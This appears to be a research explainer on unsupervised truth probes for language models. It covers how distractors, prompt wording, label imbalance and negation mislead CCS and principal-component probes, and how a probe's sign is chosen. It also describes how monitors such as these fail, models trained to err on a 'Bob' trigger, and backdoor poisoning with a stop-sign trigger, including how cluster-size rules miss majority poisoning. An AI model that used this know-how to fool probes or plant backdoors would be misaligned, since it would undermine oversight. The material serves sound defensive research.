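Truth is also a combination of the label with something else in the text, because the label "positive" is true of a good review and false of a bad one. A search for consistency can't separate the two combinations, and it tends to find the one that varies more in the activations. On a dataset about the topics of short texts, the correct choice varied more than the random word, and principal components and k-means still found the correct choice.

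### Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues next replaced "Banana" with something more common in real texts, a person's opinion. The prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and after each review it gave her verdict, positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods recovered Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. A version of another model, T5, that had been further trained to follow instructions was less susceptible at first, but showed a similar pattern once the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

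Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may detect only whether the word in Alice's verdict matches the word at the end of the text, which would be the "Banana" effect again. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

In a third experiment, the prompt didn't state Alice's view of each text. The task was to choose which of two topics a text was about, and half the texts were about companies. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and right answers otherwise. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, as Alice would. Neither general inaccuracy nor a wrong sign explains these errors, since CCS stayed accurate on the other topics, which the researchers had used to set the sign. Principal components and k-means mostly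 gave the correct topic.

This last result may not hold widely, since Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, nearly all the CCS probes gave the correct topic even though the model's answers followed Alice and its accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. CCS read the right answer from the activations while the model's output was wrong, as Burns had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Chinchilla, a model ten times as large, represents Alice's view more strongly.

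Ordinary changes in prompt wording also matter. Farquhar and colleagues used a dataset built around common misconceptions to compare a plain prompt with one that asked for a literal reading and warned against popular myths. The unsupervised probes on Chinchilla were more accurate with the second prompt. Laurito and colleagues found the same with Mistral-7B on a similar dataset, where accuracy rose from 66% to 79% for the top principal component and from 66% to 73% for CCS. A supervised probe scored 81% with either prompt. The activations evidently contained the answer both times, but the direction along which they varied most tracked it better with the second prompt.

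### How many directions look like truth

Burns could accept all of this and still hold that truth-like features are few, because he made an exception for features that a prompt brings up, and Alice came from a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues also disagree with him about unprompted features. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and superposition gives it room to represent them. Each of those beliefs would satisfy negation-consistency. Neither side has counted such features in a real model. Even if Burns is right about unprompted features, his exception covers many of the texts a safety monitor would read, because they will often contain somebody's opinion.

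Roger tried something close to the search that Burns proposed. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. Mixtures of good directions were often good too, so Roger estimated that choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits of information.

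Twenty directions needn't represent twenty different properties, though. If true texts differ from false ones along (1, 1), then the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate the two groups, even though they are at right angles. Consistent with this, Roger also found that both CCS and supervised probes fell to chance accuracy when he removed the single direction joining the average false text to the average true one. Commenters objected that this could be a general fact about linear classifiers rather than a discovery about language models. Roger's 20 probes show that high accuracy doesn't identify a unique direction, but they don't show how many truth-like features there are.

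High accuracy is also weak evidence because it may owe little to training. Roger's untrained probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets, so training would account for little of an 80% result there. Scott Emmons, an AI researcher, attributed most of CCS's accuracy to the contrast pairs, because simpler methods do almost as well on them. Farquhar and colleagues checked whether CCS and principal components also give the same answers. Two unrelated methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of questions. In every case the researchers tested, CCS and principal components agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts.

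An accidental difference between the two texts of a pair can change which feature a method finds. Schouten and Bloem describe an example from COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. They solved an eigenproblem to rank directions by how strongly the two texts of a pair contrast along them. The top direction corresponded to sentiment, with guests who "went hungry" at one end and guests who "were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best of 30 CCS runs.

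A sign of the problem had already been visible in the eigenvalues, which measure the strength of the contrast along each direction. Two eigenvalues stood out for COPA, but only one did for Amazon reviews. This check requires no labels, so it is worth running on any set of contrast pairs. But a single large eigenvalue is only mildly reassuring, because a planted word could presumably produce one too.

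### When one answer is rare

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains how subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations can also remove the truth feature when one answer is correct much more often than the other.

Suppose that truth adds +1 to the score of a true text and −1 to the score of a false one, and that a share $r$ of the questions have the answer "Yes". The "Yes" texts then average $2r - 1$ and the "No" texts $1 - 2r$. Before normalisation, the "Yes" text minus the "No" text is 2 when the answer is "Yes" and −2 when it is "No". Subtracting the averages changes these differences to $4(1-r)$ and $-4r$. Their variance is

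$$r\,\left(4(1-r)\right)^2 + (1-r)\,(4r)^2 = 16\,r(1-r).$$

| Share of "Yes" answers | Difference if "Yes" | Difference if "No" | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

When 99% of the examples have the same answer, truth has about 4% of the variance it has in a balanced set. Many other features can then have more variance than truth, so a method that looks for variance will probably find one of them instead. Even a probe on the right axis would be unreliable with the usual cut-off at zero, because the common answer scores only 0.04 and a little noise can push it below zero. Normalisation doesn't change the ranking along that axis, because it shifts every difference by the same amount.

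Performance in practice holds up better than this might suggest, until the imbalance is severe. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports a considerable loss in both accuracy and AUROC on film reviews once the split reached 20 to 80. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the loss became considerable at 10 to 90. The simple model also can't explain Canavan and colleagues' finding that probes trained only on incorrect maths solutions did as well as others.

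Safety work often has this kind of imbalance. The post's example is a set of questions asking whether an AI's plan would be catastrophic, where the answer should nearly always be "no". Canavan and colleagues tested such an imbalance using sequences of computer commands, most of them safe and a few malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A supervised probe trained on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 on the larger of two Llama 3.1 models but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Rebalancing the training set would help, but choosing which examples to drop requires labels.

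### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues propose a remedy for distractors that changes only the normalisation step. They average the two activations of each contrast pair. Truth and wording take opposite values in the two texts, so averaging should cancel them and leave what the texts have in common, such as the word "Banana". They then cluster these averages. They normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster, then train CCS or compute the top principal component as usual.

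This removes the distractor because every text in a "Banana" cluster has the same last word. The combined feature described earlier is +1 for all the "positive" texts in that cluster and −1 for all the "negative" ones, so subtracting each group's average brings both to zero. Truth still varies within the cluster, so the subtraction doesn't remove it. The accuracies for Mistral-7B on film reviews were as follows.

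| Method | Random words, usual normalisation | Random words, by cluster | Alice's verdict, usual normalisation | Alice's verdict, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |

A supervised probe scored 94% with random words and 85% with Alice's verdict, so the remedy recovers much of the accuracy that CCS lost because of the distractor. It doesn't help when the prompt's wording changes, as accuracy was nearly the same with and without it. It also made probes worse on one small model, Phi-2, in the experiment with Alice.

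The method depends on each pair's average containing no information about the answer, which Laurito and colleagues say seems true in practice but needs more study. With film reviews, for example, both texts of a pair contain the same review, so their average may well reflect whether the review is favourable. If the algorithm grouped favourable reviews together, one answer would be correct for the whole cluster, and normalisation would remove the information about truth, as it does when a dataset is unbalanced.

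### Results on newer models

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested how much the problem depends on the distractor. They gave Llama 3.1 one correct and one incorrect solution to each of many school maths problems, and marked one of the two at random. When the mark was a character's agreement with the solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. With extra punctuation they usually lost less than five points, and with a change of tense less than two. The researchers attribute the difference to the model representing agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense.

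Their results on political statements are more worrying, because these statements already had a competing feature, their political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its correctness. The only exceptions were combinations of many principal components. The same study casts doubt on Burns's suggestion of using confidence to pick out a model's beliefs. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, the methods were about as confident on the judgements, which have no correct answer, as on the maths.

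Methods that don't use probes have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that a model finds consistent with, and easy to predict from, one another. In a test on a private preference for poems about the sun, where the model was told only to judge which poem was better, the search did no better than random guessing.

A direction computed from labelled contrasts can also capture something other than the property named by the labels. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the standard way of computing a direction for correct answers mostly captures "answer-ness" instead of correctness. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. He wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then built a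 direction from each of the 36 combinations while keeping the task text identical. He compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at a right angle. The similarity was 0.9995 between directions built from the same pair of prompts but different tasks, and 0.37 between directions built from different pairs of prompts.

The wording of the prompts also reversed the conclusion about model size. With one pair of prompts, the apparent awareness of being tested rose with model size across four models (correlation +0.94). Changing only the "ordinary use" prompt changed the correlation to −0.82. Noël also found that directions with no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the test questions differed from the ordinary requests in surface form.

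### Four checks to run before setting the sign

The experiments above suggest four checks to run on an unsupervised probe. Only the first needs labels for the property of interest. None can separate truth from common belief on questions where the two coincide.

1. Compare the probe with random ones. Score a few dozen random directions on the same labelled test set, using the same rule for choosing the sign. Only the trained probe's lead over these is evidence that training found something, and the lead should be large compared with the spread among the random directions.

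2. Plant a distractor. Add one word to a random half of the contrast pairs and a different word to the rest, retrain, and see whether the new split follows the words. Then do the same with a character's stated opinion, which is a harder test. The tester knows where the distractors are, so this requires no knowledge of the right answers. A probe that passes has shown only that its feature outweighs those particular distractors.

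3. Change the prompt. Retrain with several wordings that shouldn't affect the answers, and compare the resulting splits question by question. Two splits that agree on 95% of questions, or on 5% because one has the opposite sign, probably reflect the same feature. Agreement near 50% means that the wording has changed what the probe measures.

4. Use several seeds. Train 30 to 50 CCS probes from different random starts and look at all of them, not just the one with the lowest loss. If they fall into two camps that split the questions differently, at least two features are competing. Principal components and the eigenproblem have no random start to vary, so there the thing to look for is a second eigenvalue close to the first.

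## Settling the sign with logic, cluster size or a few labels

Even when an axis passes these checks, we still don't know which of its two ends means "true". Logic can settle this if the probe also works on sentences joined by "and" or "or". The sizes of the two clusters can settle it if someone knows which answer is rarer, and a few labelled examples can if they resemble the cases the probe will be used on later. In practice, researchers nearly always use labels.

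### Why "and" works where "not" fails

Burns and colleagues describe the logical method in an appendix. It doesn't require knowing which statements are true. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one cluster and "The Sun is a planet" in the other. If the clusters follow truth, exactly one of the two statements is true, so "Cats are mammals and the Sun is a planet" must be false, and the same sentence with "or" must be true. The cluster that contains the "and" sentence is therefore the "false" cluster.

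CCS relies on negation, and its sign stays open because a statement and its negation still add up to one after "true" and "false" change places. The rule for "and" changes under the same swap. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that swapping them turns any value $v$ into $1-v$. An "and" sentence has the smaller of its two parts' values, $c = \min(a, b)$. After the swap,

$$1 - c = 1 - \min(a,b) = \max(1-a,\; 1-b),$$

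which is the rule for "or". An inverted probe would therefore treat every "and" as an "or", and this gives it away.

| First statement | Second statement | "And" sentence | The same three after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false, false, false |
| true | false | false | false, true, **true** |
| false | false | false | true, true, true |

Only the middle row breaks the rule for "and" after the swap. Two statements from the same cluster can't settle the sign, because their "and" sentence belongs in that cluster whichever sign is correct.

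Joining a statement to its negation with "and" would also settle the sign. "Cats are mammals and cats are not mammals" is false even if the probe has misclassified both halves. But such sentences are odd, and a network might represent their oddness more strongly than their falsehood.

### How far to trust a logical vote

Probes make mistakes, so the method needs many pairs and a majority vote. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and the probe separates them with 80% accuracy and independent errors. Two statements in different clusters then have opposite truth values if the probe is right about both or wrong about both, which happens $0.64 + 0.04 = 68\%$ of the time. The other 32% of pairs are half both true and half both false, so the "and" sentence is false in $68 + 16 = 84\%$ of cases.

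The probe must also read the compound sentence correctly. If it does so 70% of the time, the "and" sentence lands on the "false" side with probability

$$0.84 \times 0.7 + 0.16 \times 0.3 \approx 64\%.$$

A vote over 101 independent pairs would then give the wrong sign well under 1% of the time, and unlabelled pairs take almost no effort to make.

The 70% figure is the weak point, because CCS trains on single statements and nothing guarantees that the direction it finds carries over to compound ones. At 50% the vote is no better than chance, and below 50% each extra pair makes the wrong sign more likely. Burns and colleagues add the condition that the model must be able to work out conjunctions.

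The words "and" and "or" may also shift the score for reasons unrelated to truth. To correct for this, a tester can join the same pairs once with "and" and once with "or", measure the gap between the two scores, and then do the same with pairs from a single cluster. Both versions of a single-cluster pair should have the same truth value, so any gap there comes from the words alone, and the tester can subtract it from the first gap. This is safer than subtracting the average activation of the "and" sentences, which would also remove information about truth because nearly all of those sentences are false.

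Nobody seems to have published a test of the conjunction method. Burns and colleagues say only that it is possible "in principle", and Fry and colleagues, who mention it a year later, evaluate their probes with labels. The experiment would take little work, and the lack of a result is a good reason not to rely on the method yet.

Even a successful test would not settle what the feature represents. If Alice is consistent, she rejects "A and B" whenever she rejects B, and accepts "A or B" whenever she accepts A. A feature for Alice's beliefs would therefore pass, and the method would orient it so that the high end means "Alice believes this". A feature for majority opinion would pass too, since if most people reject B, most people also reject "A and B". The test can exclude features that don't behave like beliefs. For example, "mentions a cat" would show no gap, because it applies equally to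 the "and" sentence and the "or" sentence.

### Letting the model's own words set the sign

The label search in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, known as internal coherence maximization (ICM), settles the sign through the words "True" and "False". Each example is a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", and the search looks for the assignment $D$ of "True" and "False" with the highest score

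$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the rest. $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search typically starts from eight examples with random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

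Reversing every label can change $I(D)$ under some rules for contradictions but not others. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must have opposite labels, and they still do after a flip, so $I(D)$ stays the same. For maths problems, two different answers cannot both be true. If three solutions give three different answers and are labelled true, false and false, the flip makes two of them true, which breaks the rule. The flip would not change $I(D)$ if each question had only one right and one wrong answer.

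The other term depends on what the model has learned about the label words. If the labels were two meaningless symbols, a reversed set would be exactly as predictable as the original. The paper's example has four claims, including "honesty is more harmless than lying" and its converse. Two opposite labellings satisfy the consistency rule, but the model assigns a higher probability to "True" for the claim favouring honesty. The anchor is the ordinary meaning of "True", which the model learned from human text in pretraining.

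Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a general account along these lines. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the model assigns to them, and argue that the supervision in such methods is already present in the pretrained model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives one labelling a probability of 0.3 and its reverse 0.03. Their coherences are $\log_2 0.3 \approx -1.7$ and $\log_2 0.03 \approx -5.1$, so the first is more coherent by 3.3 bits. If the two probabilities were equal, coherence, like CCS, would leave the sign undetermined.

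ICM may have a weaker anchor than this because it predicts each label from all the others. With a hundred reversed examples in the prompt, a capable model could learn that "True" goes with false claims and predict the remaining reversed labels almost as well as if none were reversed.

The experiments suggest that this doesn't usually happen. When the researchers started the search from entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately. This is a mild test, since by default the search starts with only a handful of labels. When the whole dataset was given random labels at the start, the search often got stuck. In the main experiment on TruthfulQA, a Llama model fine-tuned on ICM's labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for one fine-tuned on the correct labels. An inverted search would have ended near 9%. In another task, the model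 had to judge which of two blog posts a man had probably written. The only consistency rule in that task still holds when every label is flipped, yet ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, so the wording of the task must have set the sign.

This anchor reflects whatever the model has absorbed. The post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, which compares ICM with simpler methods, warns that such techniques may fail where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

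We could use the same anchor for a probe by choosing the sign that agrees more often with the model's own answers. This assumes that the model mostly tells the truth. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. On hard squaring problems, a probe trained on Bob's answers had an AUROC of only 0.26 for the correct ones. Orienting a truth probe by the model's answers in that setting would probably have given it the wrong sign, and this is the kind of case where a truth probe is most useful.

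### Letting the smaller cluster decide

Computer security researchers have used cluster sizes for longer. An attacker who can add to a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. For example, the attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a sticker on them, labeled as speed limit signs. The trained model reads ordinary signs correctly but mistakes any stop sign with that sticker for a speed limit sign.

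*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-step procedure for looking for the planted examples without any trusted data.

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, such as "speed limit", collect the activations of the last hidden layer on all the training examples with that label.
3. Reduce each activation to ten numbers with independent component analysis.
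4. Split the results into two clusters with k-means.

This works because the network uses different features to reach the same answer. It recognises a real speed limit sign by the features of speed limit signs, and a planted one by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated planted from genuine examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images.

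But k-means produces two clusters even when the data are clean. Someone still has to decide whether there is any poison and, if so, which cluster contains it. Chen and colleagues compare three rules for this.

The relative-size rule needs a limit on how much of a class an attacker could have poisoned. If the limit is 20%, a cluster with less than 20% of the class's examples is suspect. Clean classes tend to split more evenly.

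The silhouette rule measures how much closer each point lies to its own cluster than to the other one. A high average means that the data form two distinct groups, and the smaller group then counts as poison. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

Exclusionary reclassification trains a new network without the suspect cluster and runs it on the cluster. The score is the number of examples that get their original label divided by the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned, because the new network classifies stop signs planted under a false label as stop signs.

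Four of the classes in their experiments show how the rules compare.

| Class | Split | Silhouette | Reclassification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4, clean | 30/70 | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Warning signs, poisoned | 29/71 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Digit 1, clean | 58/42 | 0.11 | 8.92 |
| Digit 2, poisoned | 15/85 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Size and silhouette can't tell the clean 4s from the poisoned warning signs. Reclassification separates them easily, and in all ten classes tested, it scored at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Chen and colleagues recommend it for this reason, although it requires a second round of training. Unlike size, which relies only on an assumption about the attacker, reclassification uses outside evidence. The stop signs elsewhere in the data mostly have the right label, so they serve as anchors.

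When that assumption fails, the size rule removes the genuine data and keeps the poison. Suppose 1,000 images are labeled "speed limit" and an attacker planted 600 of them. Even if the clustering is perfect, the rule marks the 400 genuine images as poison, and deleting them raises the share of poison in the class from 60% to 100%. If the attacker had planted 400 images instead, the same rule would have lowered the share from 40% to zero.

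Chen and colleagues tested up to 33% poison and assume that an attacker cannot poison more than half of a single class. In a rare class, an attacker needs few images to exceed that limit. If a dataset of 10,000 images has only 200 in one class, an attacker who adds 201 poisoned images to that class has a majority of it with about 2% of the whole dataset.

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) points to the same dependence on a poisoned minority and describes an alternative, Cluster Impurity, which blurs the images with an averaging filter and checks whether the network's answers change. It can identify poisoned images even when they are the majority, if the blur removes the trigger. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a subtle trigger such as a single altered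 pixel can prevent the two groups from separating at all.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that silhouette scores for clean sets of images overlapped with those for sets containing backdoor examples, and that many clean sets scored among the highest. The backdoors were weaknesses the researchers found in ordinary models, rather than ones an attacker had planted in the training data. This made the test harder than the one Chen and colleagues had designed their method for.

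A size rule could also orient a truth probe if someone knew roughly how often the answer is "Yes". Suppose it is "Yes" for 30% of questions and the probe is 80% accurate on both kinds. The "Yes" cluster then contains $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 38\%$ of the questions, so it is still clearly the smaller one. Under the simple model of normalisation in the previous section, truth keeps 84% of its variance in a balanced set, so the probe has a fair chance of finding it. The rule is most useful when the set is moderately unbalanced, because the clusters in a balanced set are about the same size and the probe may miss the truth feature altogether in a very lopsided one.

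Safety monitoring usually involves clusters of very unequal size. Labeling the small cluster "deceptive" because deception is rare requires separate evidence that the split concerns deception. Without that evidence, the same rule would apply the label to anything rare, including texts in an unusual language.

### Choosing the sign from labelled examples

With labelled examples, the usual procedure is to compute a probe's AUROC on a validation set and multiply its weights by −1 if the result is below 0.5, as Mallen and colleagues do. They use examples from the setting in which they trained the probe and keep that sign when they test the probe elsewhere, which is stricter than choosing the better sign on each test set.

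Different ways of using the same labels can disagree about the sign. For CCS and the top principal component, Mallen and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts scores to probabilities. They note that it occasionally chooses a different sign from the AUROC. This can happen because the slope of the fitted curve has the same sign as the difference between the two groups' average scores, whereas the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose four true statements score 1, 1, 1 and −10, and four false ones all score 0. The true statement scores higher in 12 of the 16 true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 and the sign is kept. But the true statements average −1.75, so Platt scaling would reverse it. With only a few anchors, the individual scores are worth checking for an outlier like this.

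Labels don't set the sign in every method that uses them. EleutherAI's VINC-S can include a supervised term that favours directions along which the average true and average false activations lie far apart. If these averages are $\bar{x}_T$ and $\bar{x}_F$, the term rewards a direction $w$ in proportion to

$$\left(w \cdot (\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_F)\right)^2.$$

Squaring removes the sign, so EleutherAI has to choose it afterwards. The plain difference-in-means direction, $\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_F$, uses the same two averages but keeps the sign.

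When labels are available, the unsupervised axis may be unnecessary. In EleutherAI's own comparison, averaged over all layers, the best versions of VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648 on hard questions in untruthful contexts, compared with 0.63 for difference-in-means and 0.611 for the top principal component. These gaps are too small to show whether the unsupervised axis is worth keeping. It makes most sense when labels are very scarce, because the labels then only have to determine the sign, a single bit, rather than the thousands of numbers that define a direction.

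### How many anchors a sign needs

Suppose that the axis, pointed the right way, answers a share $a$ of questions correctly. Each anchor then votes for the right sign with probability $a$. With an odd number $n$ of anchors, the majority chooses the wrong sign with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} (1-a)^k a^{n-k}.$$

At CCS's average accuracy of 71%, a single anchor is wrong 29% of the time. With five anchors, a majority vote gives the wrong sign when at least three are wrong. The probability is 12.3% for exactly three, 2.5% for four and 0.2% for all five, for a total of 15%.

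| Accuracy of the axis | 1 anchor | 5 anchors | 25 anchors | 101 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 71% | 29% | 15% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A couple of dozen labels are therefore enough to orient a decent probe, and they bring its expected accuracy close to what it would be with the correct sign. With one anchor, the expected accuracy of a 71% probe rises from 50% to $0.71 \times 0.71 + 0.29 \times 0.29 \approx 59\%$. Five anchors raise it to 65%, and 25 to 70%. A weak axis needs far more anchors, as the 55% row shows, and may not be worth orienting.

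The calculation assumes that every anchor is labeled correctly, that the anchors come from the same population as later cases, and that the probe's errors on the anchors are independent. Wrong labels raise the risk modestly. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, each anchor gives the correct sign with probability $0.71 \times 0.9 + 0.29 \times 0.1 \approx 67\%$, and the risk with 25 anchors rises from 1% to about 4%.

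Dependence among the anchors raises the risk more. Suppose the 25 anchors are five facts, each in five paraphrases, and the probe gets all five versions of a fact right or all five wrong. Then there are only five independent votes, and the risk is back to 15%.

### How many anchors an identity needs

Choosing a feature from a large dictionary takes more labels than choosing a sign. Take 16,384 candidate features, a typical size for a small sparse autoencoder, and suppose that exactly one of them tracks the property of interest, without error. Treat every other feature as a coin toss that matches each label half the time. A given wrong feature matches all $n$ labels with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of false matches is about

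$$16{,}384 \times 2^{-n} = 2^{14-n}.$$

The expected number of false matches falls to one at 14 labels. To bring the chance of any false match below 1%, $2^n$ must exceed 1,638,400, which takes 21 labels. If each feature could have either sign, the number of candidates would double, which would require one more label.

This bound assumes that each wrong feature matches each label with probability one half, independently of its matches on the other labels. The wrong features don't have to be independent of one another. Real dictionaries violate the one-half assumption because some features closely resemble the right one. A feature that agrees with the right feature on 90% of cases matches all 21 labels with probability $0.9^{21} \approx 11\%$. Bringing this below 1% takes 44 labels, or 459 if the two features agree on 99% of cases.

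The right feature is also unlikely to be perfect. If it is correct 71% of the time, it will almost certainly miss some of 21 labels, so the question becomes which feature matches the most. The chance that a coin-toss feature matches at least 71% of $n$ labels is at most $2^{-0.131n}$. The 0.131 is the information in bits that one such noisy match provides, and comes from

$$1 + 0.71 \log_2 0.71 + 0.29 \log_2 0.29 \approx 0.131.$$

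By this bound, about 107 labels reduce the expected number of chance rivals to one, and about 158 reduce it to below 0.01. At the same accuracy, settling a sign took only 25 labels.

In both versions, the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane prove a similar result for continuous variables in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025). They start from an unsupervised method that has recovered a dataset's underlying variables, but in an unknown order and with unknown scales. Independent component analysis leaves nearly the same ambiguity. To find the variable for a given concept, they fit the concept's labels as a weighted sum of all the variables, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and choose the variable with the largest weight. In the simplest case, where the concept and variable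 differ only in scale, the sign of that weight also gives the variable's orientation.

Let $d$ be the number of variables, $\delta$ the acceptable risk of error, and $p$ the number of terms used to describe each variable, which is 1 in the simplest case. The theorem gives a sufficient number of labels that is proportional to

$$p + \sqrt{8p \log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta).$$

The constant in front grows with the noise in the labels and shrinks as the link between the variable and its concept gets stronger. With $p = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the expression is about 64 for ten variables and about 126 for 16,384, so more than 1,600 times as many candidates require only about twice as many labels.

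The experiments used synthetic data and rendered images rather than language models, and the results depended heavily on the quality of the unsupervised step. The table below shows the share of variables that the linear version of the method matched to the wrong concept.

| Data and unsupervised method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% |
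| Synthetic time series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% |
| Images of 3D objects, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% |

DMS-VAE recovered the true variables of the time series much more accurately than iVAE, so each label was more useful. Labels are an inefficient way to repair features that mix several properties.

The theorem also requires the variables to be nearly uncorrelated, with correlations below about 0.07, though in practice the method worked with considerably higher correlations. But Fokkema and colleagues point out that if two variables are perfectly correlated in the labelled data, no amount of data is enough to determine which of them is the concept.

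### Which anchors to choose

In their paper's example of how this goes wrong, a model meant to learn the concept "cow" from photographs taken in Switzerland may learn "mountains" instead. Ten thousand more Swiss photographs would increase the model's confidence in this mistake, but a few photographs of cows on a beach would expose it.

Anchors for a truth axis can share a confound in the same way. If the axis tracks familiarity instead of truth and all the anchors are well-known facts, nearly every anchor indicates the same sign. The majority-vote formula would put the risk of a wrong sign close to zero, because it accounts only for random errors, and this one is systematic. If there is a 10% chance that a confound shared by all the anchors points the axis the wrong way, the total risk is about $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.013 \approx 11\%$ with 25 anchors and still 10% with a thousand.

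Good anchors therefore vary in everything other than the property they are meant to fix. For a truth axis, this means including true statements that sound unlikely and false ones that many people believe, on several topics and in several wordings. About half the anchors should be true, and "Yes" should be the right answer about equally often for claims that sound true and claims that sound false. Each label should rest on something firmer than the labeller's judgement, such as arithmetic or a physical measurement. Some anchors should also come from the kind of text the probe will be used on, even if they are harder to label. Easy labels from another task are a weaker substitute. Canavan and colleagues combined labels from easy tasks with unsupervised training on hard ones, and found that this only partly made up for misleading features and unbalanced data.

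Counting the votes separately for each kind of anchor also helps. If the axis gets all of 20 everyday facts right and all of five popular misconceptions wrong, the overall vote is 20 to 5, which suggests a good probe with a clear sign. The separate counts, 20 to 0 and 0 to 5, show that the axis tracks familiarity and that neither sign would make it a truth probe.

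## Testing whether the sign holds in other contexts

Anchors taken from one kind of text determine an axis's sign only for that kind of text. On another kind, the same axis may rank true and false statements in the opposite order. Adding the word "not" to the statements can be enough to reverse the order.

### What negation does to a truth axis

Vicidomini wrote true and false versions of each fact in a set, both with and without a negation. He computed a truth direction for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, from the affirmative sentences alone and tested it on held-out facts. The direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction computed from both kinds of sentence reached 0.954 on the negated ones, so the activations did contain information about whether those sentences were true.

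Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain failures of this kind with two directions. True statements always lie on the same side along the first, a general truth direction. Their side along the second depends on polarity, which is whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The table below gives invented coordinates for each sentence, first along the general direction and then along the polarity-dependent one.

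| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | "The Sun is a star." (2, 3) | "The Sun is a planet." (−2, −3) |
| Negated | "The Sun is not a planet." (2, −3) | "The Sun is not a star." (−2, 3) |

A probe fitted on the top row points along (2, 3). It scores the true affirmative sentence at 4 + 9 = 13 and the false one at −13. In the bottom row, it scores the true sentence at 4 − 9 = −5 and the false one at 5, so the false sentence now scores higher. The direction (1, 0) scores every true sentence at 2 and every false one at −2.

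The second coordinate is positive for both sentences that mention a star and negative for both that mention a planet. It tracks whether the two things named in the sentence belong together, regardless of the "not". For affirmative sentences, this is the same as tracking whether the sentence is true.

More generally, let truth shift an activation by $g$ along the general direction and by $q$ along the polarity-dependent one. A true negated sentence then scores $g^2 - q^2$ on the affirmative probe, which is negative whenever $q$ is larger than $g$. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is

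$$\frac{g^2 - q^2}{g^2 + q^2}.$$

Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between the two truth directions. If they are equally long, $q$ is about 1.56 times as long as $g$, and the affirmative probe should invert, as it did.

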